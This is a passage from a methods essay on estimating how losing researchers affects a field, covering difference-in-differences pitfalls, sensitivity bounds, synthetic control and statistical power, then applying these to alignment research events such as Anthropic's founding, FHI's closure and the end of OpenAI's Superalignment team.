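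The counts don't have to follow a Poisson distribution. Azoulay and colleagues explain that the estimates remain reliable in large samples if the equation for the average is right and the standard errors allow for the counts' actual variation.

Zeros can also be missing from the data. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026), a preprint on ChatGPT and academic publishing, uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. OpenAlex lists a country's output in a field only for years with at least one article, so the preprint had to add zeros for 5,385 of its 13,860 combinations of country, field and year. Without them, a country that stopped publishing in a field would disappear from that field's data instead of showing a fall to zero.

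### Counting events rather than observations

The 2019 study contains about 1.26 million yearly counts but only 452 deaths. A subfield that has a busy year tends to have another one next, so treating every count as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues clustered the standard errors by star, meaning they grouped the subfields linked to each star and allowed observations within a group to be correlated.

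The size of the correction depends on how closely they move together. If each event affects m equally sized topics and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The stars who died had an average of 6.8 subfields each. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is √2.16, or about 1.5. If each star's subfields were perfectly correlated, the factor would be 2.6, and the 3,076 subfields would contain no more information than 452 independent ones.

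*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent methods, points out that clustering works well only with many treated and many untreated clusters. Clusters of uneven size make the problem worse. One of the stars had 57 subfields and half had four or fewer. A study of nine stars with four subfields each and one with 57 would have only about 93²/(9 × 4² + 57²) = 2.5 effective clusters. In his reanalysis of economics papers, Hull left out comparisons that had fewer than ten effective clusters, or in which one cluster supplied more than a quarter of the information, because their estimates and standard errors were likely to be unreliable.

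### Events that happen in different years

Deaths and closures rarely all happen in the same year. The standard regression, called two-way fixed effects, gives each unit and each year its own constant and adds a single term for units that have already experienced the event. If the effect grows over time, the differences in timing can even give the estimate the wrong sign.

Suppose three topics would each have 40 new papers a year if they kept their leaders. Topic A loses its leader at the start of year 2 and topic B at the start of year 3, while topic C keeps its leader. Losing a leader reduces a topic's output by four papers in the first year and 20 in the second.

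| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Topic B | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| Topic C | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With only A and B in the data, the regression averages two comparisons:

½[(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)] + ½[(B₃ − B₂) − (A₃ − A₂)]

= ½[−4 − 0] + ½[−4 − (−16)] = +4

The comparison in year 2 is sound because B still has its leader. In year 3, however, the regression compares B with A, which is falling faster, so B's loss looks like a gain. In effect, the regression gives A's loss of 20 papers a weight of minus one half. The resulting estimate is that losing a leader adds four papers a year, although the true average over the three affected observations is (−4 − 20 − 4)/3 = −9.3. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) works through a similar case.

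Adding topic C changes the estimate to −4, which has the right sign but is less than half the size of the true average. So a large group that never experiences the event helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

Corrected estimators never use an affected unit as a comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator takes each group of units that the event reached in the same year, g, and estimates its effect in each later year, t:

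effect(g, t) = (average for g in t − average for g in g − 1) − (the same change in units not yet affected by t)

With topic C in the data, this gives −4 and −20 for A and −4 for B, which average −9.3. Without C, no topic is unaffected in year 3, so only A's first-year loss can be estimated. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's imputation estimator gets the same results by fitting the unit and year constants to the unaffected observations only, predicting what the affected ones would have been, and subtracting those predictions from the observed values.

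A regression with a separate term for each year since the event would also recover −4 and −20 here, because the loss follows the same course in A and B. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) proposes tests of that condition, since the older regression is more precise when it holds. According to the review of recent methods, if the course differs between groups, even the estimates for the years before the event can be wrong, and topics with parallel trends may appear to have been diverging. The plot of those earlier years should therefore also come from a corrected estimator.

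How much this matters varies between fields. Hull estimates that statistically significant results with the wrong sign occur only 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of the time in economics, while the corrected estimators' standard errors are 9 to 40 per cent larger on average. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same approach to two business journals and found more disagreement, with the sign changing in 18 to 25 per cent of comparisons. His comparisons come from only about 30 papers, so a single paper can change the results considerably. Disagreement was most common where no unit stayed unaffected throughout and where units entered or left the data partway through. A study of researchers would have the second problem if it dropped people when they stopped publishing.

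*Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) explains that negative weights tend to fall on the later years of data for units that the event reached early, especially when there are few years before the event or when almost every unit is eventually affected. The 2019 study of star deaths is fairly safe from this problem, since it has ten comparison subfields for every treated one. Azoulay and colleagues added them partly because the regression would otherwise have compared each subfield with others that lost a star in different years. That comparison could be misleading if deaths change a subfield's trend and not just its level.

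### What a flat line can hide

Similar trends before the event are reassuring only if the data could have revealed a difference. Suppose that a topic is losing two papers a year relative to its comparisons for reasons unrelated to the event. Two years before the last pre-event year, the gap would be four papers. If the standard error is five papers, a test would detect that gap only about 13 per cent of the time. Five years after the last pre-event year, the same drift would look like a loss of ten papers. The investigator should work out how large an undetected drift could be and compare it with the estimated effect.

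Rambachan and Roth's method, published in 2023, turns this into a calculation. Instead of assuming that the trends would have stayed parallel, it limits how far they could have diverged. Let δₜ be the gap between treated and comparison units that would have existed in year t without the event. One version of the limit, known as relative magnitudes, is

|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M × (largest yearly change in the gap before the event)

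The first section gave an example with gaps of 1, −1 and 0 papers before a death and −5, −10 and −14 after it. The largest yearly change before the death was two papers. If M is 1, the gap could have drifted by up to two papers a year without the death, or six by the third year. The death's effect in that year is therefore between −20 and −8 papers. The range includes zero only if M is at least 14/6, or about 2.3, which would require the gap to drift more than twice as fast as it ever did before the death. In real applications, researchers also allow for sampling error, which widens the range.

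The value of M at which a result stops being significant shows how fragile the result is. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Google and the discussion site Reddit, reports values of 0.3 for the number of comments a day and 0.5 for the number of people writing them. Those results therefore depend on the trends being much closer to parallel after the event than at their worst before it.

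A second version limits how much the slope of the gap can change from one year to the next. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that a limit of zero is the same as extending the earlier trend in a straight line. The first section's other example had gaps of 8, 4 and 0 before the death and −4, −8 and −12 after it, so extending the line accounts for the whole apparent loss. If the slope could change by up to one paper a year, the effect in the third year after the death would lie between −6 and +6 papers.

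The choice between the two versions should depend on the pattern of the earlier gaps. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses relative magnitudes because its gaps moved up and down around zero rather than steadily in one direction. There is no formula for choosing M, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) objects that applied researchers may find the choice difficult. The relative-magnitudes limit also depends on a single worst year, which might be a decade before the event. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that some earlier periods can count for more than others. Giving recent years more weight would make sense in a fast-changing field.

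### A ChatGPT effect that began before ChatGPT

*Conversion Without Redistribution* contains a good example of an earlier trend that looked like an effect. It tests whether ChatGPT mainly helped poorer countries that already had substantial research capacity. If so, the countries with more capacity among the 71 low-income and lower-middle-income countries should have pulled ahead after 2022 in fields that depend heavily on writing, such as marketing and education, compared with fields such as organic chemistry. At first, a country with capacity one standard deviation above the average seemed to have gained about 6.6 per cent more articles in the writing-heavy fields (exp(0.064) = 1.066).

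But the yearly estimates showed that these countries were already pulling ahead before ChatGPT was released, so the preprint adds a term that lets their advantage change by a constant amount each year.

| Outcome (logarithm) | Estimate without the trend | Estimate with the trend | Standard error with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | +0.064 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Highly cited articles | +0.066 | +0.037 | 0.035 |
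| Articles with foreign coauthors | +0.098 | −0.043 | 0.030 |

None of the estimates that include the trend is statistically distinguishable from zero. *Conversion Without Redistribution* concludes that its design cannot show that ChatGPT caused the advantage, which is reasonable because the advantage was already growing.

Adding a trend can also remove a real effect. Suppose the gap is zero for three years before an event and then −5, −10 and −15, so the average loss is ten papers. If a regression fits one straight line through all six years, plus a step at the event, much of the decline is absorbed by the line and the estimated step is only −2.5. The outsiders' gains in the 2019 study also built up gradually. Estimating the trend only from the years before the event and then extending it is safer, as in the second version of Rambachan and Roth's method.

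### Spillovers into the comparison group

If the event also changes the comparison group, the estimate will be wrong even if the two groups followed parallel trends beforehand. Plotting only the gap between the groups can hide this, so the investigator should also plot each group separately. For example, if the comparison topics suddenly start growing faster when a leader in another topic dies, researchers may be moving into them.

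Another check is to repeat the analysis with comparison topics at different distances from the event. In the first section's worked example, people moving into the comparison topics raised the estimated loss from 12 papers to 14. Using topics too remote for those people to move into would have given the correct figure of 12. But remote topics are also more likely to differ in other ways, so an estimate that changes with distance could reflect either problem. Azoulay and colleagues lost few comparisons when they removed related subfields, because their subfields were so narrow that few were related. In a small field where everyone knows everyone else, removing related topics might leave no comparisons.

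Spillovers can also make an effect look too small. If a leader's death also discourages people in the neighbouring topics used for comparison, both groups decline and the difference between them understates the loss.

### What few events cost

In the 2019 study, the estimated effect on outsiders' papers was 0.082 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.029. Precision depends on the square root of the number of events, so a similar study of ten deaths would have a standard error of about

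0.029 × √(452/10) = 0.195

The smallest effect this study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is 2.8 × 0.195 = 0.546, using the same multiplier of 2.8 as for near-miss studies. Since exp(0.546) = 1.73 and exp(−0.546) = 0.58, the study would reliably detect only a rise of at least 73 per cent or a fall of at least 42 per cent.

| Events | Standard error | Smallest detectable rise | Smallest detectable fall |
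|---|---|---|---|
| 452 | 0.029 | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.062 | 19% | 16% |
| 50 | 0.087 | 28% | 22% |
| 25 | 0.123 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.195 | 73% | 42% |

The 2019 study was only just large enough to detect the effect it found. A study of ten events would usually miss an effect of that size, and any significant estimate it did produce would be far too large. With a standard error of 0.195, an estimate would have to be at least 1.96 × 0.195 = 0.38, or a rise of 46 per cent, to be significant.

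This scaling assumes that the events are independent and that each provides as much information as an average death in the 2019 study, with a similar number of subfields, similar yearly counts and as many years of data. It also assumes the same number of comparison units per event. Effects would have to be larger to be detected in a field where output varies more from year to year, or in one too young to have many years of data before the event.

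The figures for ten events are probably too small, because the multiplier of 2.8 comes from the normal distribution, which suits large samples. For ten clusters, a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom is more appropriate and gives a multiplier of about 3.1. The thresholds then become a rise of about 85 per cent or a fall of about 46 per cent. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin published their data as *Replication data for: Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), so an investigator could test the scaling by repeatedly drawing ten of the deaths at random and seeing how much the estimates vary.

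Extra comparison units are a poor substitute for extra events. If outcomes vary equally among treated and comparison units, the standard error is proportional to √(1/T + 1/C), where T and C are the numbers of each. With ten treated units, increasing the comparison units from ten to 100 reduces the standard error by 26 per cent. Increasing them from 100 to an unlimited number reduces it by only another 5 per cent.

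### A single event

Sometimes there is only one event to study, such as the closure of a laboratory or the departure of a founder. Perhaps no single topic followed the same path as the affected one before the event, but a weighted average of several topics might have. Synthetic control constructs this average using weights that are zero or more and add up to one, chosen to keep the average as close as possible to the affected topic before the event.

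| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected topic | 40 | 44 | 50 | 45 |
| Topic P | 30 | 32 | 35 | 38 |
| Topic Q | 60 | 68 | 80 | 92 |
| ⅔ P + ⅓ Q | 40 | 44 | 50 | 56 |

Topic P is smaller than the affected topic and grows more slowly, while topic Q is larger and grows faster. A mixture of two thirds P and one third Q matches the affected topic exactly for the first three years. In year 4 the mixture reaches 56 papers and the affected topic has 45, so the estimated effect is 45 − 56 = −11 papers. In practice, three years are far too few, because with enough comparison topics some mixture will fit a short series by chance.

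The usual standard errors aren't useful with only one treated unit, so investigators run placebo tests. They pretend that each comparison unit had the event and build a synthetic control for it from the others. For every unit, they divide the typical gap between the unit and its synthetic control after the event by the typical gap before it, so that a poor fit from the start isn't mistaken for a large effect. The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, with a ratio at least as large as the treated unit's. Even if the effect is enormous, the p-value can't be lower than 1/20 = 0.05 with 19 comparison units, or 0.10 with nine.

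Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, applied the method to arXiv, a site where researchers post preprints. The mathematics archive listed 47,127 papers between January and August 2026, 33.5 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Since other archives were growing too, they built a synthetic mathematics archive as a weighted mixture of 18 of them, using monthly data from 2018 to 2025. Astrophysics received the largest weight, at 13 per cent, then condensed matter physics at 11 per cent and theoretical high-energy physics at 10 per cent. A penalty on large weights kept the mixture from depending on one or two archives. The synthetic archive reached 42,113 papers, so the real one had 11.9 per cent more.

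Extending mathematics' own earlier trend gives much less stable estimates than the synthetic control. The excess is 37 per cent if the trend starts in 2018 and 62 per cent if it starts in 2020. The synthetic control's estimate stays between 10.6 and 11.9 per cent whether it starts in 2018, 2019 or 2020, though it varies more with the choice of archives.

| Comparison archives | Estimated excess in 2026 | Error before 2026, relative to the main set |
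|---|---|---|
| Main set of 18 | 10.6% to 11.9% | 1 |
| Main set plus mathematical physics | 9.6% to 11.2% | 0.9 |
| Main set without computer science, quantum physics and statistics | 14.5% to 14.9% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Six archives outside physics | −3.4% to +11.3% | 2.3 to 3.7 |

Nee and colleagues left mathematical physics out of the main comparison set because many of its papers also appear in the mathematics archive. Including it lowers the estimate, and removing three other archives that probably share methods or authors with mathematics raises it. Spillovers would produce both changes if whatever increased mathematics papers also increased papers in nearby fields. Nee and colleagues set aside the results from the six archives outside physics because a mixture of those archives followed mathematics poorly before 2026.

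In the placebo tests, mathematics had the largest ratio among the 15 archives with an adequate fit, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/15 = 0.067. Even this is probably too favourable, because one archive always ranks first and mathematics was chosen for study after its surge had been seen. Applying the same method to earlier years, when the gap should have been close to zero, gave gaps of 1.1 per cent in 2023, 1.9 per cent in 2024 and −6.6 per cent in 2025, so the method can be wrong by more than half the size of the 2026 estimate.

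Nee and colleagues say that their synthetic control identifies an anomaly in mathematics submissions, not how much of it is due to AI. Researchers in the comparison archives had the same AI tools, so any increase that AI caused in every field cancels out. January 2026 is where Nee and colleagues chose to stop fitting the model, not the date of a particular change in AI. In late 2025 and January 2026, arXiv also expanded its requirements for authors to be endorsed before submitting. Nee and colleagues list responses to such policies among the possible reasons for the surge, because authors may have changed when and how much they submitted.

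A few more events make placebo tests much more informative. If three of 20 topics lose their leaders, there are 1,140 ways to choose three topics from 20, and the investigator can calculate the average effect for each. The smallest possible p-value is then less than 0.001, compared with 0.05 when only one topic loses its leader. This assumes that every set of three topics was equally likely to lose its leaders, which is easier to defend for sudden deaths than for resignations.

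## Measuring the influence of one alignment researcher or group

People who work on AI already make strong claims about what would have happened without alignment research. Some think alignment researchers sped up the development of more capable AI, which most of those researchers had hoped to avoid. Others think alignment research changed little, because companies would have done the same work to make their products usable. Investigators can test parts of both claims, using different evidence for each.

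### Two claims and what would test them

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers sped up AI. One of his main examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei worked on the method, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. But Ngo points out that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger that was trained only on examples.

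The raters' preference is evidence that RLHF was useful, but it doesn't show how long other people would have taken to develop it. To estimate that, an investigator needs dated records of rival projects and evidence that the rivals were independent. By Ngo's account, many were not, because alignment researchers led this work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and DeepMind began a serious push to build large language models only after Irving arrived from OpenAI. Treating DeepMind as an independent rival would make OpenAI's researchers look easier to replace than they were.

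The answer also depends on how many people we imagine removing. Suppose that each of the three companies would develop a usable chatbot at a rate of 0.5 a year, and everybody else together at a rate of 0.25. Without one company, the combined rate is 1.25 and the expected delay is 1/1.25 = 0.8 years. Without all three, it is 1/0.25 = 4 years. The three companies together can therefore matter a great deal even if no single one matters much.

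Christiano also argues that faster progress now uses up the easy improvements and so slows progress later. If he is right, a study of the first few years would overestimate the total speed-up. Ngo objects that people have used this argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI, which leaves little that could slow progress afterwards. Studying one researcher's departure can't settle this, because the disagreement is about how fast the whole industry progresses later.

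Sceptics often argue that companies would have studied models' internal computations (interpretability) anyway, because customers dislike products nobody can explain. If so, companies that sell AI to banks and hospitals should have invested in interpretability even when they employed nobody from the safety community. To support the sceptics' argument, this work would also have to be of the same kind as the safety community's. A count of all interpretability papers would not be a fair test, because a method that explains why a model refused somebody a loan may be useless for finding out whether a chatbot is concealing its aims.

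Finding that the companies most concerned with safety publish the most on interpretability would not be enough either, since they may publish more on everything. Better evidence would come from an event that removed safety-minded people or money from some interpretability groups and not others, such as the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. If a company lost its interpretability researchers and promptly hired others from outside the safety community to do the same work, commercial demand was probably enough to sustain that work.

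### Why a resignation differs from a death

Unlike scientists who die suddenly, researchers who resign choose when to leave, often for reasons related to their research. Someone with a promising idea may leave to start a company, and the topic then grows for reasons largely unrelated to the move. People who resign can also persuade colleagues to join them.

Researchers who change companies also keep working, and usually take their topics along. Suppose a researcher adds seven papers a year to a topic at whichever of two companies employs them. If the researcher dies while at the first company, the company and the field each lose seven papers a year. If the researcher moves to the second company instead, the first still loses seven, but the second gains seven, so the field loses nothing. Comparing the changes in the two companies' output would give a gap of 14 papers a year.

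A researcher's move between two companies measures only the effect of relocation, even if the companies would otherwise have followed parallel trends. After Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind, for example, he helped start work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. His departure from OpenAI cannot show what the field would have been like without him, because he went on doing similar work at a rival.

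### Professors who left for industry

Relocation is less of a problem when the outcome is measured among people who stayed behind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) studied the students of North American universities that lost AI professors to industry. They counted 211 departures between 2004 and 2018, with the annual number rising from one to 40. Of these professors, 149 joined companies and 62 founded their own. Seventy of the 211 also kept a university post.

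The main outcome was how many graduates went on to found AI startups. The sample contained 504 such founders, who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. The equation in the 2022 manuscript is

ln(1 + Foundersⱼₜ) = αₜ + θⱼ + βLeftⱼₜ + φRankⱼₜ + εⱼₜ

Foundersⱼₜ is the number of people who graduated from university j in year t and later founded an AI startup. Leftⱼₜ is the share of the university's AI professors who left each year, averaged over the six years before graduation. Rankⱼₜ is the ranking of its computer science department, and αₜ and θⱼ are constants for each year and university. β therefore measures whether a university that lost more of its AI professors then produced fewer founders than its own record and the general trend would predict.

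Universities produced fewer founders when the departing professors had tenure. A rise of one standard deviation in tenured departures, or about two percentage points a year, lowered the number of founders plus one by about 5 per cent. Gofman and Jin describe this as a 5 per cent fall in founders, but adding one to small counts shrinks percentage changes. The average university had 0.67 founders a year. Adding one gives 1.67, and a 5 per cent fall reduces that to 1.58, so founders fall from 0.67 to 0.58, or by about 13 per cent. Students' startups also raised about 20 per cent ($1.66 million) less early funding after a similar rise in tenured departures four to six years before the founder graduated.

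Something else could have caused both the departures and the shortage of startups. A university in financial trouble might lose professors and also teach its students badly. But then its graduates should also have founded fewer non-AI software companies, and Gofman and Jin found no such drop. A local recession should mainly have hurt founders who stayed in the city where they had studied. But 87 per cent of the AI founders started their companies elsewhere, and the departures affected them more than those who stayed.

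Timing provides another check. If a shock caused both the departures and the fall in student entrepreneurship, the fall should appear soon afterwards. Departures four to six years before graduation mattered more for the number of founders than recent ones. Gofman and Jin infer that students missed out on knowledge, since those who enrolled after a professor left could not learn from them. The timing is less clear for funding. The manuscript's introduction reports no significant effect of departures in the last three years before graduation, but its results show that funding fell by 17 per cent after tenured professors left in that period, which is significant at the 5 per cent level.

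Gofman and Jin also looked for signs that the best students had gone elsewhere. The number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall after professors left. Students also did not found fewer startups when their former professors' companies had raised more money, as they might have if those companies were hiring would-be founders.

A shock that affected only AI could still explain the results. Suppose Google tried to hire a university's AI professors and offered its AI students high salaries at the same time. Fewer students would start AI companies because they had better alternatives, while founders of other software companies would be unaffected. Gofman and Jin reply that employers already knew the top universities, where the effect was strongest, and would not have needed four years to find the students. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule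 it out, because salary offers may also have risen most at the top universities.

An alignment study could copy this design. It would follow doctoral students whose alignment professors moved to companies and compare them with students of other AI subjects in the same departments. It would measure what those students lost, but not what the professors' new colleagues gained. The follow-up would also have to last years, since the founders in Gofman and Jin's study started their companies more than two years after graduating, on average.

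### What a move does to a publication record

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on the people who move. It links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay from 2001 to 2021. The annual earnings needed to be in the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year grew from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s.

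Akcigit and colleagues studied how moving to industry changed researchers' output by comparing those who moved with others of the same age and field who went from one academic post to another. Because both groups changed jobs, the comparison avoids some of the differences between people who move and people who stay. By the third year after the move, the researchers in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers than the academic movers, obtaining about six times as many patents and earning 63 per cent more.

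The two groups followed similar trends in the three years before they moved. But someone who plans to stop publishing and build products has a good reason to choose industry, and that plan may not show in their earlier papers. Some of the 65 per cent may therefore reflect plans these people had before they moved.

Counting papers could understate the influence of a researcher who moves to a company. Someone who would have published six papers a year at a university would publish about two at a company, but some of the research missing from the count may have continued in private. Patents reveal part of it, but nobody patents a finding that a safety test doesn't work. The data end before the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show how companies' later hiring has changed these patterns.

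### Three events in alignment research

Three organisational changes may be natural experiments. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The table gives the most plausible study design for each.

| | Anthropic's founding (2021) | FHI's closure (April 2024) | End of Superalignment (May 2024) |
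|---|---|---|---|
| Treated topics | RLHF and the scaling of language models | Interruptible agents, confined AI systems and truthful AI | Supervising models more capable than their supervisor |
| Comparison topics | Other topics whose leaders stayed at OpenAI | Topics of similar size at institutes that could still hire | Equally new topics at companies that kept their teams |
| Main outcome | Papers by remaining OpenAI staff and by outsiders | Papers by former staff and by outsiders | Papers by OpenAI staff, former team members and outsiders |
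| Where people went | Anthropic | Companies, governments, charities and universities | Other teams at OpenAI, and Anthropic |

**Anthropic.** Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team and led the training of GPT-3 before he and several colleagues founded Anthropic, where they continued the same research. According to Ngo, the company's first paper was about training a language assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a later one applied RLHF to the assistant, much as OpenAI and DeepMind were doing with theirs.

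The founders chose whether and when to leave. If they left partly because they expected language models to become far more useful, research on their topics would have grown wherever they worked. OpenAI also gained an alignment leader that year when Leike arrived from DeepMind, so DeepMind is not a clean comparison. Researchers cannot use the founders' departure to determine what the field would have lacked without them, but they could use it to study how similar research develops at two companies, provided they don't treat the companies as independent discoverers.

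The **Future of Humanity Institute** (FHI) was a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. It closed for reasons that seem largely unrelated to the prospects of alignment research. According to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred FHI from hiring or raising money starting in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg worked at FHI and says his account is not unbiased. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* also attributes the closure to the faculty, but relies on statements from FHI's side.

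The main difficulty is dating the loss. FHI had about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, but its lead researchers left gradually after the freeze, and its largest team became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021. Little of FHI remained when it closed in April 2024, so comparing the months before and after would miss most of the loss. Starting the study in 2020 would be better, although the pandemic began that year.

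FHI's output on alignment might have fallen even without the freeze. Sandberg explains that the institute tried to develop neglected topics until others took them up, then moved on to new ones. Its closing statement says that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres now pursue questions that FHI once struggled to keep alive. The obvious institute to compare it with, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is too closely connected to FHI, since an FHI administrator became the Centre's first executive director.

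This event is still the most promising of the three for the narrow question of how losing a university post affects an alignment researcher's work. If the freeze also prevented renewals, an investigator could compare researchers whose contracts happened to end in 2020 or 2021 with those whose contracts ran until 2023. The university had presumably set those dates before anyone knew about the freeze. With so few staff, though, the study could detect only a very large effect.

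**Superalignment.** OpenAI announced this team in July 2023, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received close to that much and that executives repeatedly refused its requests for more. Sutskever stopped taking part in the team's work after voting to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

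Both leaders announced their resignations on 14 May 2024. Fortune (2024) confirms that date for Leike, but Kahn puts Leike's announcement three days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work inside the company. According to Quartz, OpenAI said that other research groups would absorb the team's work. Leike later joined Anthropic.

So the team ended partly because its research was already in difficulty. Leike wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI's priorities were changing too. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models already in development much more than theories about future ones. Fortune reported that OpenAI also created a new safety committee before the end of the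 month. A study could estimate the combined effect of disbanding the team and the other changes at the time, but could not isolate the value of the team's members.

### A design for the Superalignment team

The Superalignment event is still useful for working through a design, because the dates are public and the topic is narrow. The estimand would be the change in yearly papers on the team's topics over the two years from June 2024, compared with what would have appeared if OpenAI had kept the team under the same conditions, including the shortage of computing power. The estimate would not show what the team might have achieved with the resources OpenAI had promised.

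The investigator would first list everyone who belonged to the team before November 2023, and keep them on the list even if they later left. The source papers would be those they posted between 2021, when Leike joined OpenAI, and 13 May 2024, including the team's December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

Alignment has no professional indexers to assign subject headings, so the investigator would have to compare titles and abstracts directly. A simple method gives each paper a weight for every word, with rarer words counting for more, and calculates

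similarity = Σₖ aₖbₖ / (√Σₖ aₖ² × √Σₖ bₖ²)

where aₖ and bₖ are the weights of word k in the two papers. The result is 1 if both papers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose the only words are "supervision", "weak" and "image", and the source paper has weights of 2, 1 and 0. A paper with weights of 1, 1 and 0 has a similarity of 3/(√5 × √2) = 0.95, while one with weights of 0, 1 and 3 scores 1/(√5 × √10) = 0.14.

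Each word should be weighted by its rarity in papers posted before November 2023, so that later changes in vocabulary don't affect the weights. To set the minimum similarity, people who don't know when the papers appeared could judge whether the two papers in each sampled pair address the same problem. The sample should include pairs that use different terms for the same idea, because researchers in a young field often rename things.

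The investigator would compare Superalignment with company research teams of similar size and age that kept their leaders and whose early papers attracted similar numbers of citations. The comparison should exclude teams at Anthropic and any others that hired from Superalignment. The investigator would define every team's topic by the same procedure, because the source papers all predate the event and automatically belong to the topic, while later papers have to pass the similarity test. That difference alone would produce a fall after May 2024, but most of it should cancel out in the comparison.

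The period before the event should end in October 2023, before the dispute over Altman. The investigator would leave out November to May, when the team was already losing its influence, and report the first year afterwards separately, because many of that year's papers would already have been under way. A serious weakness is that the team existed for only four months before the dispute, so most of the earlier record reflects its members' work in other groups.

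The results should then show who wrote the papers. In this invented example, the number of papers on the comparison topics grew by half, so the expected number of papers is 1.5 times the earlier number.

| Papers a year by | Before | After | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 10 | 3 | 15 | −12 |
| Former team members elsewhere | 0 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 78 | 75 | +3 |
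| Total | 60 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The topic as a whole has as many papers as expected, because former members of the OpenAI team wrote nine elsewhere and outsiders wrote three more than expected. A study of OpenAI alone would miss these papers and wrongly suggest that four fifths of the expected research had disappeared. The lack of an overall decline also doesn't mean that the team's members did not matter, since they wrote most of the replacement papers.

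Since this is a single event, the investigator would build a synthetic control for the total and run the usual placebo tests on the comparison teams. As a second placebo test, the investigator would pretend the team had ended in October 2022 and use only the data up to October 2023. A large gap between the actual and synthetic totals after the false end date would mean that the method produces apparent effects where none exist.

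A third placebo would use OpenAI's papers on unrelated subjects, such as image generation. In the table, OpenAI published 3 papers on the team's topic against an expected 15, a ratio of 0.2. If it also published only half the expected number on other subjects, much of the fall probably came from greater secrecy across the company. Adjusting for that would raise the ratio for the team's topic to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a fall of 60 per cent instead of 80.

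### What to count

Secrecy affects every study of company research, because the number of papers is the number of projects a company finishes multiplied by the share it publishes. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects a year and publishes half of them. If it later finishes 120 but publishes only 30 per cent, its papers fall by 28 per cent, from 50 to 36, even though its research has grown by 20 per cent.

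Posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum include some of the influential work that papers miss. Christiano made many of his most influential arguments in posts, so counting only papers would understate his role. But votes on those posts are a poor measure of quality. Ngo found that he had once strongly downvoted a post critical of work at AI companies, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. Instead of counting votes, an investigator could trace when an idea first appeared and which later posts and papers used it.

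Some influential documents are never made public. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long argument that AI would keep improving with more computing power, but never released it. After Irving joined DeepMind, he recreated a paper he had written at OpenAI, to persuade his new colleagues that a model could learn a great deal from language alone. A count based on public documents would give neither researcher credit for this work.

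System cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its tests and safeguards, provide more direct evidence of which methods developers use. An investigator could record when each developer first named a method and whether that developer had hired anyone from the group that invented it. If developers that had hired no one from the group adopted the method just as early, its spread probably did not depend on researchers changing jobs. The record should also show whether the card only mentions the method, the developer applied it, or its results changed a decision about release. A method's absence from a card is weak evidence that the developer did not use it, since developers choose what to disclose and may use their own names for other people's methods.

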